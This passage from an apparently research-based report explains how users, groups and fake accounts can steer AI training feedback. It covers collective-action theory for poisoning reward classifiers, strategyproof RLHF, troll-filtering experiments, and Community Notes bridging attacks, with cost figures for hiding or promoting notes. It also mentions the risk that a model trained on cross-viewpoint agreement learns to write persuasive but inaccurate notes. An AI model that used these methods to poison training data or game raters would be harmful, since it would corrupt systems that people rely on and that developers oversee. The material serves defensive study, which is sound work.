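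Attackers with many accounts could avoid both defences, so the researchers also tried discarding individual votes that contradicted a strong prediction. In the strictest version, the site would ignore a vote for the weaker model if the existing scores gave the stronger one more than a 70% chance of winning. The best attacks still raised a model by at least six places. The filter would also discard many honest votes. If honest users preferred the stronger model 75% of the time, the filter would ignore the other 25% of their votes. If rigged votes had already pushed a model's score too low, the filter would discard some of the honest votes that could have corrected it.

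## Theory: how much a small group can move, and what prevention costs

In some experiments an attacker needed a certain share of the training data, while in others a few hundred examples were enough no matter how much other data there was. Research on algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate the data they supply to influence an AI system, explains much of the difference. A developer can come close to combining ratings in a way that leaves nobody anything to gain by lying, but the known methods either reduce quality or need unusually good data, and their guarantees cover only people who act alone.

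### Coordination as a source of power

Most studies of poisoned data take the developer's point of view. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues took the point of view of gig workers and consumers, and called their approach "decidedly not adversarial". One person among millions has almost no effect on what a system learns, so they asked how large a group would have to be to change it.

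They started with classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. A simple reward model that predicts a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down is a classifier. Suppose a tenants' union wants such a model to predict a thumbs-down for answers that get its country's deposit law wrong, so its members ask about deposits and mark the wrong answers down. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal. The signal is whatever the group's examples have in common. The group's success, $S$, is the share of new examples with the signal that the trained classifier labels as the group wants. They proved that:

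$$S \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\Delta+\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\cdot\xi$$

- $\alpha$ is the group's share of the training examples.
- $\xi$ is the share of everyone else's examples that already carry the signal.
- $\Delta$ measures how firmly those other examples oppose the group. If 80% of them have the opposite label and 20% have the group's label, $\Delta$ is 0.6.
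- $\varepsilon$ measures how far the classifier falls short of an ideal one on examples with the signal, from 0 to 0.5.

This is the formula as corrected in 2024, after Etienne Gauthier found a mistake in the original treatment of imperfect classifiers.

Suppose the union supplies one example in 1,000, everyone else disagrees with it ($\Delta=1$) and the classifier is ideal ($\varepsilon=0$). The first fraction is then 999 and the second is 1. If one in 10,000 of the other examples concerns the same kind of answer, the union's success rate is at least 1 − 999 × 0.0001, or about 90%. If one in 100 does, the formula gives a minimum of 1 − 9.99, which is below zero and so guarantees nothing, though the union might still succeed. If the classifier is not ideal, the 90% minimum falls to about 87.5% at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and to 50% at $\varepsilon=0.4$.

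The proof relies on the fact that an ideal classifier answers each question with the majority label in its training data. The group therefore fails on a question only if other people's labels against it outnumber their labels for it by at least the group's own number of examples. Other people have a limited number of examples with the signal, so they can outvote the group on only a limited number of questions. The group needs few examples to influence a rare subject because few other people are there to outvote it.

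The formula does not depend on whether the group is right, so a landlords' association of the same size could teach the classifier the opposite equally well.

### Why a fixed number is sometimes enough

The formula seems to be about shares, but it becomes simpler when it uses numbers of examples. If the group supplies $G$ examples and $m$ of everyone else's examples carry the signal, then with an ideal classifier:

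$$S \ge 1-\Delta\cdot\frac{m}{G}$$

The guarantee does not depend directly on the total amount of data. Suppose a group gives 200 ratings, and one in 1,000 honest ratings concerns the same kind of answer and opposes the group. With 10,000 honest ratings, ten oppose the group, and its guaranteed success is 95%. With 100,000, a hundred oppose it, and the guarantee falls to 50%. With a million, there is no guarantee. But if nobody else rates that kind of answer, $m$ is zero, and adding honest ratings on other subjects does not change the guarantee.

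This fits the experiments fairly well. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, no ordinary document contained the trigger phrase. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attackers faced thousands of opposing judgements when they had no trigger. Dilution therefore protects an answer only if the honest feedback is about that answer or ones the model treats as similar.

Taken literally, the formula also implies that one example is enough if nobody else uses the signal, yet Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents. This is probably because a model can be trained on a phrase a hundred times without learning to respond to it. Such a model is far from ideal on examples containing the phrase, and the guarantee disappears as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5. Hardt and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Manoj and Blum that a fixed number of examples is enough to plant a backdoor in a two-category classifier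 if the model can memorise enough.

The theory also covers only the classifier, not the language model that a developer then trains with it.

### Thirty thousand résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a website for freelancers. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict which of ten computing skills each person had. In one set of tests, the group's members inserted an unusual character into their résumés every 20 words and changed the skill label to one they had chosen. The group consistently controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 altered résumés out of 25,000, or under 0.5%. How often they inserted the character made little difference. Longer training made the group more successful, as the theory predicts, because a better-trained model is closer to ideal.

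The group did worse when its members could change the text but not the label. To get the chosen skill onto the model's list of predictions, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had that skill, or 1% to 5% of all the résumés, depending on the skill. Even then, the model did not reliably rank the skill first. When the researchers scrambled some of the labels at random, the group could much more easily get the skill into first place, because the scrambling weakened the other patterns in the data.

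A user who presses thumbs-down chooses the label, so explicit ratings resemble the easier task. If a developer instead infers ratings from users' behaviour or gets them from its own annotators, a group has less control over the label and would probably need more people.

Hardt and colleagues also considered groups that want a system to ignore something. For example, tenants with foreign-sounding names might want a chatbot to stop giving them worse advice than it gives others. The group gives each of its examples the label that would be most likely if nobody knew the name. If knowing the name changes the probability of a label by an average of one percentage point, a group that makes up about 17% of the data is guaranteed 90% success with an ideal classifier. A group planting a signal that appears in one in 10,000 ordinary examples needs only 0.1% of the data for the same guarantee. Smaller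 groups might also succeed at either task. But if the comparison holds in practice, people who want a system to stop discriminating have a much harder job than people who want it to respond to a rare phrase.

### Who has a reason to join

A group has to form before it can do any of this. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs each person $c$, that members get a benefit equal to the group's success $S$, and that everyone else gets a fraction $\gamma$ of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile if $S-c>\gamma S$, or:

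$$S > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the effort of joining is 0.2 on a scale where the benefit of success is 1. If only members benefit, as when freelancers mark their own résumés, $\gamma$ is zero and people should join once the group's chance of success exceeds 20%. A corrected answer about deposits helps almost every tenant, whether or not they took part. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the chance of success would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible, so no purely self-interested tenant would join. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces this problem, known as free-riding, to the economist Mancur Olson. People also join campaigns out of anger or loyalty, as GPT-4o's supporters did. Free-riding doesn't hinder one person who runs a hundred fake accounts, because that person doesn't have to persuade anyone else to join.

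Commercial groups have a more direct and much stronger reason to take part than the tenants, though both are equally able to influence the classifier. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) considers sellers on a platform that promotes some offers. If promotion adds \$100 to a seller's revenue and the planted signal doesn't put customers off, each member gains at least $S$ × \$100 on average, where $S$ is the success rate. When the signal is at most half as common as the group's share of the data and the classifier is ideal, $S$ is at least 50%, so the average gain is at least \$50.

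### Several groups at once

A popular system may face several campaigns at once. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. In one test, each group succeeded almost every time when it acted alone, but success could fall to about 25% when both acted together. The groups wanted different labels and had inserted different characters, but the software that splits text into pieces for the model treated the two characters as identical. With another pair of characters, which already appeared occasionally in the résumés, the groups did not interfere with each other and even helped each other slightly when few people took part.

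Tenants in two countries could have the same problem if each group marked down answers that were wrong for its own members. A model that couldn't distinguish between the countries might learn that every answer about deposits is bad. Both campaigns would then fail even though the ratings were truthful, and neither group would know why.

Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10, 20 and 50 people who gave chosen films the highest or lowest possible rating on a recommendation site. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were. Pushing films out of users' top ten seemed easier than getting films in, presumably because there are only ten places. When one group promoted its films while another demoted different ones, they hindered each other, even though the researchers had drawn the two groups from people with very different tastes.

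Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the formula to any number of groups. With an ideal classifier, the guarantee for group $c$ is:

$$S_c \ge 1-\Delta_c\,\xi_c\cdot\frac{1-\bar\alpha}{\alpha_c}-\xi\cdot\frac{\bar\alpha-\alpha_c-\beta_c}{\alpha_c}$$

The first penalty is almost the same as before, except that $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of all the groups' shares. The second comes from rival groups. $\beta_c$ is the combined share of other groups that want the same label as group $c$, so the numerator of the last fraction is the combined share of groups that want a different label. $\xi$ is the largest share of any group's examples that carry another group's signal.

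Suppose the tenants' union and a landlords' association each supply 0.1% of the examples and want opposite labels. As before, one in 10,000 ordinary examples carries the union's signal. If 10% of the association's examples also carry it, the union's guarantee falls from 90% to 80%. If all of them do, the guarantee falls to zero. An association ten times the size could have the same effect by including the signal in only 10% of its examples. This offers some reassurance to a developer who worries about capture, but only where the opponents also organise, and for most complaints about a chatbot, nobody on the other side would know there was a campaign.

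*Sync or Sink* (2025) extends the theory to several groups and to noise, such as members' mistakes. In the simplest case, members who forget the instructions just make the group smaller. If half of the union's members rate as they normally would, its guarantee in the original example falls from 90% to 80%.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, argue that a group's members need to estimate their chances of success before they start, because changing their data may be risky for them. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, provide a formula that a group can use while knowing little about the other groups. The formula allows for chance in a training set of limited size, which makes its estimates very cautious. If a group supplies 10,000 of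 100,000 examples with one signal that nobody else uses, there are two possible labels and the classifier is ideal, the formula guarantees about 98% success, with 90% confidence. For a group that supplies 1,000 of a million examples, it guarantees nothing, because the allowance for chance is about a hundred times the group's share. Groups with under 0.5% of the résumés succeeded easily, so a small union that relied on this formula might give up a campaign that would have worked.

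### Limiting the influence of each example

Hardt and colleagues also analysed models that learn gradually. Each training example pulls the model's parameters in some direction, and the parameters settle where the pulls balance. In the simplest case, a group can hold the parameters at values it chooses if its total pull matches everyone else's. Suppose ordinary examples pull away from those values with an average strength of 1, and the group can write examples that pull back with a strength of 99. The group then needs 1% of the data. If the developer limits the strength of every pull to 1, the group needs half the data.

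A limit helps much less when other people hardly care. If ordinary examples pull away from the group's choice with an average strength of only 0.01, about 1% of the data is again enough, even with the limit.

Differentially private training combines such a limit with random noise, so that no single example has much effect and nobody can learn much from the model about whether a given example was in the data. But the guarantee weakens quickly for groups. If one example can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of 1.1, the guarantee allows a hundred examples to change it by a factor of almost 14,000, which is hardly a limit. Even so, *Crowding Out The Noise* found that differentially private training can impede collective action, according to Battiloro and colleagues. It would presumably impede a union with a true complaint as much as a company with a false one, since the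 noise is the same for both.

### Ninety mild ratings and ten extreme ones

A developer can also change how it combines people's opinions. Suppose 100 people rate the seriousness of a fault from 0 to 100, and the developer fixes any fault with a combined rating above 10. Ninety people give ratings spread evenly from 4 to 6, and ten give 100. If the developer uses the mean, the combined rating is 14.5, so it fixes the fault. If it uses the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, the combined rating is about 5.1, so it does not.

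Without the ten, the mean and the median would both be 5. The ten move the mean by 9.5 but the median by only 0.1. Exaggerating doesn't help them move the median, which would have shifted just as far if they had said 7 instead of 100.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their opinion, whatever the others report. The median has this property when people are choosing a single number and each wants the result as close as possible to their own view. Suppose someone thinks the fault deserves a 6 and the median is lower. Saying 100 won't raise the median, because 6 is already above it, and saying 3 could only lower it. With the mean, that person could gain by saying 100.

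Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings already prevent this kind of exaggeration, because users can't choose how strong a rating is. But a user can rate many answers, which has much the same effect unless the developer limits each user's total influence.

### What one dishonest rater can do

Training a language model is a harder problem because it involves many qualities at once and the developer has to infer people's preferences from their choices. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models this problem mathematically. Each rater compares pairs of answers that the developer selects. The developer estimates how much weight each rater puts on each quality, such as accuracy or warmth, and trains the language model to maximise the raters' average satisfaction.

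They showed that two existing methods for learning from people with different tastes are not strategyproof. One of their proofs uses an example with two raters. Suppose a lawyer cares only about accuracy and a counsellor cares only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a combined score of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model learns to write A. Now suppose the lawyer pretends to dislike warmth as much as the counsellor likes it. Their ratings of warmth cancel out, leaving A with 0.5 and B with 0.75, so the model learns to write B. This raises the lawyer's satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the counsellor's from 0.5 to 0.

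Under one existing method, a single dishonest rater can leave raters' average satisfaction near zero, even when nearly the maximum was possible. The rater does this by claiming an extreme preference about a quality nobody really cares about. Collecting more comparisons from everyone doesn't help, because the developer only learns the false preference more precisely. The researchers constructed this worst case for a proof and don't estimate how often anything like it would happen.

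### The price of full protection

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, every fully strategyproof method can in some situations achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, where $k$ is the number of raters. With a hundred raters, that is 1%.

The proof uses a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. Under this version, a strategyproof rule, which gives no voter a reason to lie, must either follow the wishes of one particular voter or consider only two options fixed in advance. Suppose the rule always follows one of ten raters, who values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99. The other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule chooses A, which gives an average satisfaction of 0.1, though B would have given 0.999. A rule that considers only two options does just as badly if everyone dislikes both.

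The researchers therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, meaning that raters can still gain by lying, but not by much. It uses each rater's own comparisons to estimate the weight they give each quality and how uncertain that estimate is. It then takes the median weight for each quality across the raters. Because the estimates are uncertain, each median could fall within a range, and the method trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians.

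The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons that rater supplies, so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The method also approaches the best possible result with enough raters and comparisons. But it assumes the developer can adjust each quality independently. That often won't be true of a chatbot, where making an answer shorter may also make it less complete.

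The method also needs many comparisons from each rater. One term in the upper bound on its loss of quality grows in proportion to $k/\sqrt{n}$, so a developer who doubled the number of raters would need four times as many comparisons from each to keep that term steady. Professional annotators could supply thousands, but most chatbot users leave only a few ratings. The developer would also have to know which ratings came from the same person, which conflicts with removing user IDs to protect privacy. Finally, raters in this model can't choose their own questions, whereas ordinary users can, and the attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiments relied on that freedom.

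### Groups and fake accounts

The guarantee covers one rater who lies while everyone else's data stays the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not extend it to groups or fake accounts, and a simple example shows that it can't cover every group.

Suppose three companies and two ordinary users rate whether a chatbot should recommend each company's product. Each company values a recommendation of its own product at 3 and of each rival's product at −1. Each user values every recommendation at −2. If everyone rates honestly, each product gets 3, −1, −1, −2 and −2, so the median is −1 and the chatbot recommends nothing. No company can change this alone, because if one pretends to like a rival's product, three of the five raters still oppose that product.

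But the three companies can agree to praise all three products. Each product's median rating then becomes positive, so the chatbot recommends all three, even though four of the five raters honestly oppose each recommendation. Each company gains 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, while each user loses 6.

Using fake accounts is even simpler. In the earlier example, someone with 91 accounts could outnumber the 90 people who gave mild ratings and raise the median to 100. On a question that only three honest people had rated, four accounts would be enough. The median is therefore weakest on rare subjects, where collective action also takes the least effort. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the people the model should serve. A developer has to establish this by other means before the median can offer much protection.

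### When attackers and victims give the same ratings

Now suppose the ten people who rated the fault 100 are tenants who lost their deposits because they followed the chatbot's answer, and the other ninety had no deposit at stake. All the ratings are honest, but the median is still 5.1, so a developer going by the median ignores the only people the answer has harmed. Using the mean would get the answer corrected, but it would also let ten liars force a change to an answer that was right.

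Adding more raters wouldn't close the gap between the median and the mean. If a tenth of a much larger population were badly harmed, the mean would stay near 14.5 and the median near 5.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method approaches the best average result only because, under their assumptions, the median gets closer to the mean as the number of raters grows. That need not happen when a few people bear nearly all the harm.

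No formula based only on the ratings can solve this problem, because the 100 numbers are the same whether the ten are attackers or victims. Changing the answer is a mistake if they are attackers, and not changing it is a mistake if they are victims. Randomising the choice doesn't help. A rule that changes the answer 30% of the time will be wrong about attackers 30% of the time and about victims 70% of the time, and the two error rates add up to 100% whatever probability is used.

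A developer can still choose the less harmful mistake, but the choice requires information that the ratings don't contain. Suppose 90% of such patterns come from attackers, and ignoring a real victim does 20 times as much harm as changing a sound answer. Over 100 cases, always making the change does 90 units of harm, while never making it does 200. The developer should make the change even though most of the complaints are false. If ignoring a real victim were only five times as harmful, never making the change would do 50 units of harm and be the better policy.

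Some developers could use more than the current ratings, such as each account's age or past ratings. Bridging, for example, uses past ratings to give weight to a judgement only when people who usually disagree with each other support it. Such records help if they are hard for attackers to imitate and the victims' records don't resemble the attackers'.

In the deposit case, staff can check whether the law supports the ten tenants, and the answer doesn't depend on who they are or how many accounts they have. Staff have no such check for a dispute about something like warmth. To settle that kind of dispute, the developer would need to find out who the ten people are and what the chatbot's behaviour did to them, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the harm to them against the preferences of the other ninety. Karan and colleagues point out that describing users as attackers and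 developers as defenders assumes that the system is worth defending as it is.

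## Tests of weighing raters by their record and by agreement across groups

A developer who knows which ratings came from the same account can use that account's history to decide how far to trust it. The simplest method gives less weight to people whose earlier ratings look unreliable. Another method, bridging, uses the history to look for agreement between people who usually disagree. Researchers have tested the first method on small sets of chatbot data, while X and Meta use bridging to decide which fact-checks to show the public.

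### Judging the person or the rating

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) simulated a chatbot whose users teach it which messages are safe and which are offensive. The training set had only 200 messages, and each simulated user labelled about ten. Half of the users were honest and half were trolls.

Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Master trolls did the same with messages that were hard to classify, and lazy trolls often labelled at random. Safe trolls called everything safe, and unsafe trolls called everything unsafe. Gaslight trolls sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe.

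To find bad labels, the Meta team divided the training data into parts and predicted each part's labels with a model trained on the other parts. They treated a user's label as suspicious if the model disagreed with it. They compared removing each suspicious label, removing everything from users with too many suspicious labels, and doing both. The table gives the error rates of the final models. With honest users only and no filter, the error rate was 4%.

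| Method | Ordinary | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data (perfect knowledge) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

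Removing whole users worked less well against ordinary trolls than removing single labels, because these trolls were right a fifth of the time and removing them discarded their good labels too. Combining the two methods worked best against nearly every kind of troll.

A softer version averages the model's confidence in a label with its confidence in the same user's other labels, so a person's record helps decide whether the label is kept. Suppose two people each give a label that the model thinks is 40% likely to be right. The model's confidence in their other labels averages 90% for the first person and 20% for the second. If the label and the record count equally, the scores are 65% and 30%, so a cut-off of 50% keeps the first person's label and removes the second's.

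Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. Against gaslight trolls, it raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because nobody had labelled any messages of that kind correctly. An organised group that rates a subject nobody else rates would have the same advantage.

The filter also can't distinguish a troll from someone who is right when most people are wrong. If most users approve of a chatbot's answer about deposits because it is correct in their country, tenants elsewhere who mark it down will look suspicious. A filter that removes users entirely would also discard their ratings on every other subject.

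On real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot, a method that used a person's other messages again did better than one that used each message alone. But this test included only 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the task was to find rude or useless messages, not dishonest ratings.

### Honest users who can't see the result

A rater's good record is less useful if the rater can't tell whether the AI system succeeded. *Learning through Discernment* tested this in a setting with no trolls. A small language model practised shopping in a simulated online store and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. It started at about 13 points out of 100. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it improved for about a week and then lost much of that gain.

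The researchers also tried using a separate model to read the simulated users' reactions. An early version mistook polite remarks, such as thanks for trying, for approval. On the first night, three of its five runs each learned from one to three failed attempts misread this way, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of the attempts they had learned from were failures. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, which may or may not explain the decline.

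In a second test, the model worked in customer service, and the simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether it had done what they asked. They often thanked it for tasks it had failed. As a result, 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures, and the share of exam tasks completed by the larger of the two models tested fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered that model's score, to 13%, so misplaced thanks explain only part of the drop.

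These were very small models with simulated users, and a chatbot that learns from millions of ratings would be unlikely to collapse because of three bad ones. The problem of customers who can't see the result applies more widely. A tenant may sincerely thank a chatbot for wrong advice and discover the mistake months later in court. Checking the tenant's record for dishonesty would find nothing wrong.

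### How bridging discounts one-sided support

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by researchers at Stanford and X, describe the core calculation. It predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

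$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the overall average.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency.
- $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone, by finding the values that best predict all the ratings on the site. People who have rated notes similarly therefore get similar viewpoints. On X, the difference between viewpoints mostly corresponds to political orientation.

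Once the algorithm has a leniency and a viewpoint for each rater, scoring a note is like fitting a line to points on a graph. The algorithm subtracts the overall average and each rater's leniency from the ratings, then plots what is left against the raters' viewpoints. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's viewpoint, and the line's height at viewpoint zero is the note's helpfulness.

Suppose a post misstates the law on deposits and two people write notes to correct it. Twenty people rate both notes, 15 with a viewpoint of 0.5 and five with a viewpoint of −0.5. All the raters have average leniency, and $\mu$ is 0.2. Each note gets 15 helpful ratings and five unhelpful ones. Note A's helpful ratings all come from the larger group. Note B gets 12 from the larger group and three from the smaller one.

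For note A, the average rating minus $\mu$ is 0.8 in the larger group and −0.2 in the smaller one, so the line's value at viewpoint zero is 0.3. For note B, the figures are 0.6 and 0.4, and the value at zero is 0.5. Note A scores lower because the raters' viewpoints can explain much of its support.

The algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the effect is like starting every note with about nine extra ratings that show no helpfulness. The pull on a note's viewpoint is only a fifth as strong, so when viewpoint and helpfulness could both explain a rating, the algorithm leans towards viewpoint. Using these settings, the two notes would score:

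| Ratings, in the same proportions | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0.30 | 0.50 |

To appear publicly, a note currently needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. Note B passes with 60 ratings, but note A never does. Note A would also fail if the smaller group didn't rate it at all, because its score would stay below about 0.36 no matter how many people with a viewpoint of 0.5 called it helpful.

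X also requires, among other checks, at least four helpful ratings from each side. It weighs raters by their record too, removing those whose ratings match a note's outcome less than two thirds of the time. On November 10, 2025, X introduced a second system, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core calculation has first assessed them. Even so, X published only about 11% of the 857,256 notes in Laprevotte's data from that date to the end of August 2026.

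### Hiding good notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every honest rater rated every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With about as few ratings per note as on X, it usually left more than 40% of them unpublished, even without any attackers. That figure rose above 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

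The researchers then added raters who marked down helpful notes from one side only. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If honest raters were already polarised or chose which notes to rate according to viewpoint, as few as 5% of raters doing this could hide at least 90% of the targeted notes.

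The check on raters' records worked while there were few attackers. In a related test, where attackers marked down helpful notes from both sides, the check failed once they made up about 12% of raters. By then the attackers had changed the outcomes it used to judge all raters, so their own ratings no longer looked inaccurate.

X's data included about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be more than 57,000 people. But the simulated attackers were suppressing a whole class of notes, and hiding a single note takes far fewer people. In simulations by Laprevotte, one established account could hide 24% of a sample of published notes, and five could hide 66%. Publishing a note that was still waiting for approval was harder, with five accounts succeeding for 4% of notes and 20 accounts for 67%. These simulations approximated the core calculation and left out X's other safeguards, so the real system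 is probably harder to manipulate. It still makes sense that hiding a note is easier than publishing one, because a group needs support from the other side to publish a note but only has to disrupt agreement between the sides to block one.

### Feigned agreement

A group can also pose as both sides of a disagreement. Selvam and colleagues first trained a small model to predict a note's viewpoint and helpfulness from its text. They then had each of 100 simulated accounts rate 100 existing notes as someone with an assigned viewpoint would. The algorithm gave the accounts viewpoint scores from −0.4 to 0.4. If these accounts later rate the same note helpful, their agreement looks like agreement between people with opposing views.

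The researchers calculated how many such ratings would push a note over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for 7.0% of recent notes with helpfulness below the median of 0.24. This share rose to 10.7% if attackers could imitate the most extreme viewpoints found among real users. None of the notes that X had scored as clearly unhelpful could be promoted with so few ratings, so the attack works better for mediocre notes than for terrible ones.

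An unhelpful rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note likes it and has a viewpoint near −0.5. If someone at −1 then marks the note unhelpful, the line through the ratings becomes steeper and crosses viewpoint zero at a higher point. The algorithm in effect predicts that people on the other side would like the note even more.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note with ten ratings would cost about \$30.50. Most of this would pay for phone numbers to verify ten accounts. X has since added a check that calculates a separate score from the ratings of contributors it has chosen to ask, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the main one. If X asked one account in a hundred, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, which would cost about \$3,000. A company or a government could afford that, but a thousand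 accounts acting together would be easier to detect. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way. The researchers tested the attack only in simulation and only against the core calculation, and they don't report that anyone has used it on X.

Weighing raters by their record within the bridging calculation might not stop this attack. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) gives each rater a sensitivity, which measures how well their ratings track a note's estimated helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. The model multiplies this sensitivity by the note's helpfulness when predicting a rating, so someone whose ratings follow only their politics has little influence on the note's score. On 45 million real ratings, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the existing one on widely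 rated notes. Simulated groups attacking notes from the other side also moved the scores much less. But Selvam and colleagues' accounts used each note's predicted helpfulness when building their rating history, so they might earn a high sensitivity.

Fifty real people could use the same method without fake accounts, just by spending a few weeks rating notes as if they held different views.

### Publishing by precedent

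Waiting for more ratings makes some attacks harder but delays good notes, often until most people have seen the post. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings provide stronger evidence than those of notes X has already published. The rule uses four measures for each side: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters and the number of raters with strong viewpoints.

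A new note has to do at least as well as five published notes on all eight measures. It also needs minimum support, and no rejected note may have done at least as well on every measure. It must still meet all these conditions after the rule adds one imaginary rating that opposes the note as strongly as possible.

On past data, the rule published 75.4% of the notes X had published, plus 35,945 others. Laprevotte judged quality using ratings from people X had shown notes to at random. These raters called the rule's extra notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X had published. When both systems published a note, the rule published it a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

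Adding the rule to X's core calculation made it harder to hide notes but easier to promote them. One established account could hide 5.6% of the sampled notes, down from 24.4%, but five such accounts could promote 17.7%, up from 4.0%. Requiring a note to pass even without its strongest supporting rating reduced the share that five accounts could promote to 11.9%, but also removed almost half of the extra notes.

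A test on past data can't show how people would have reacted to notes that X never displayed. Some of the early approvals also looked premature. Of the extra notes that the rule approved before X made their status final, 34.1% no longer met the rule's conditions when that status was set. Precedent would be harder to apply to chatbot feedback, because developers have no comparable public record of the complaints they accepted and rejected.

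### Training language models on agreement

Bridging could also provide a reward for training language models. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose letting AI systems write notes while only people rate them. In their training method, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, a reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The developer would use these predictions to calculate the draft's likely helpfulness score, then train the language model to write notes with higher scores. If this worked, a group whose members all shared one viewpoint would have less influence on the model than if every rating counted equally.

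Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, list four risks:

- Models may learn to write persuasive notes that appeal to everyone but aren't accurate.
- Human writers may lose interest if AI systems write most of the notes.
- Notes may become bland, because inoffensive writing is a safe way to win support from both sides.
- AI systems may write more notes than people can rate.

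The first risk seems the most serious, because people who disagree about politics can still share a false belief, and a model trained on their agreement would learn to repeat it. To limit blandness, the researchers suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach, though this wouldn't make the notes more accurate.

Later results mostly concern AI systems that write notes, and don't show what training on predicted agreement would do. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, found that 13.07% of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.02% of human ones, and only 1.12% reached unhelpful status, compared with 4.13% of human ones. This could mean that the AI notes were blander, but they also arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which makes either status less likely.

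*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI writer that uses feedback without retraining its language model. Once a note has three ratings, a simple statistical model predicts whether X will publish it, and the writer deletes the note if publication looks unlikely. The writer repeats this check every minute as ratings arrive. This saves raters' time, but a few early raters might get a note deleted before anyone else has rated it.

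*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compares notes by their helpfulness scores and by how quickly they get a verdict. These measures can show whether feedback makes notes more popular across viewpoints, but they would not detect a model that was learning to write persuasive but wrong notes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but its method trains a model on which scientific papers get more citations and doesn't involve bridging.

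Bridging would be harder to use for a chatbot's feedback than for notes. The algorithm estimates people's viewpoints from many ratings of the same notes, whereas a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person. A developer could ask many users to rate the same answers or treat similar answers as one. Either way, there would be too few ratings per person, as with Kleine Buening and colleagues' method.

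### Complaints that only one side supports

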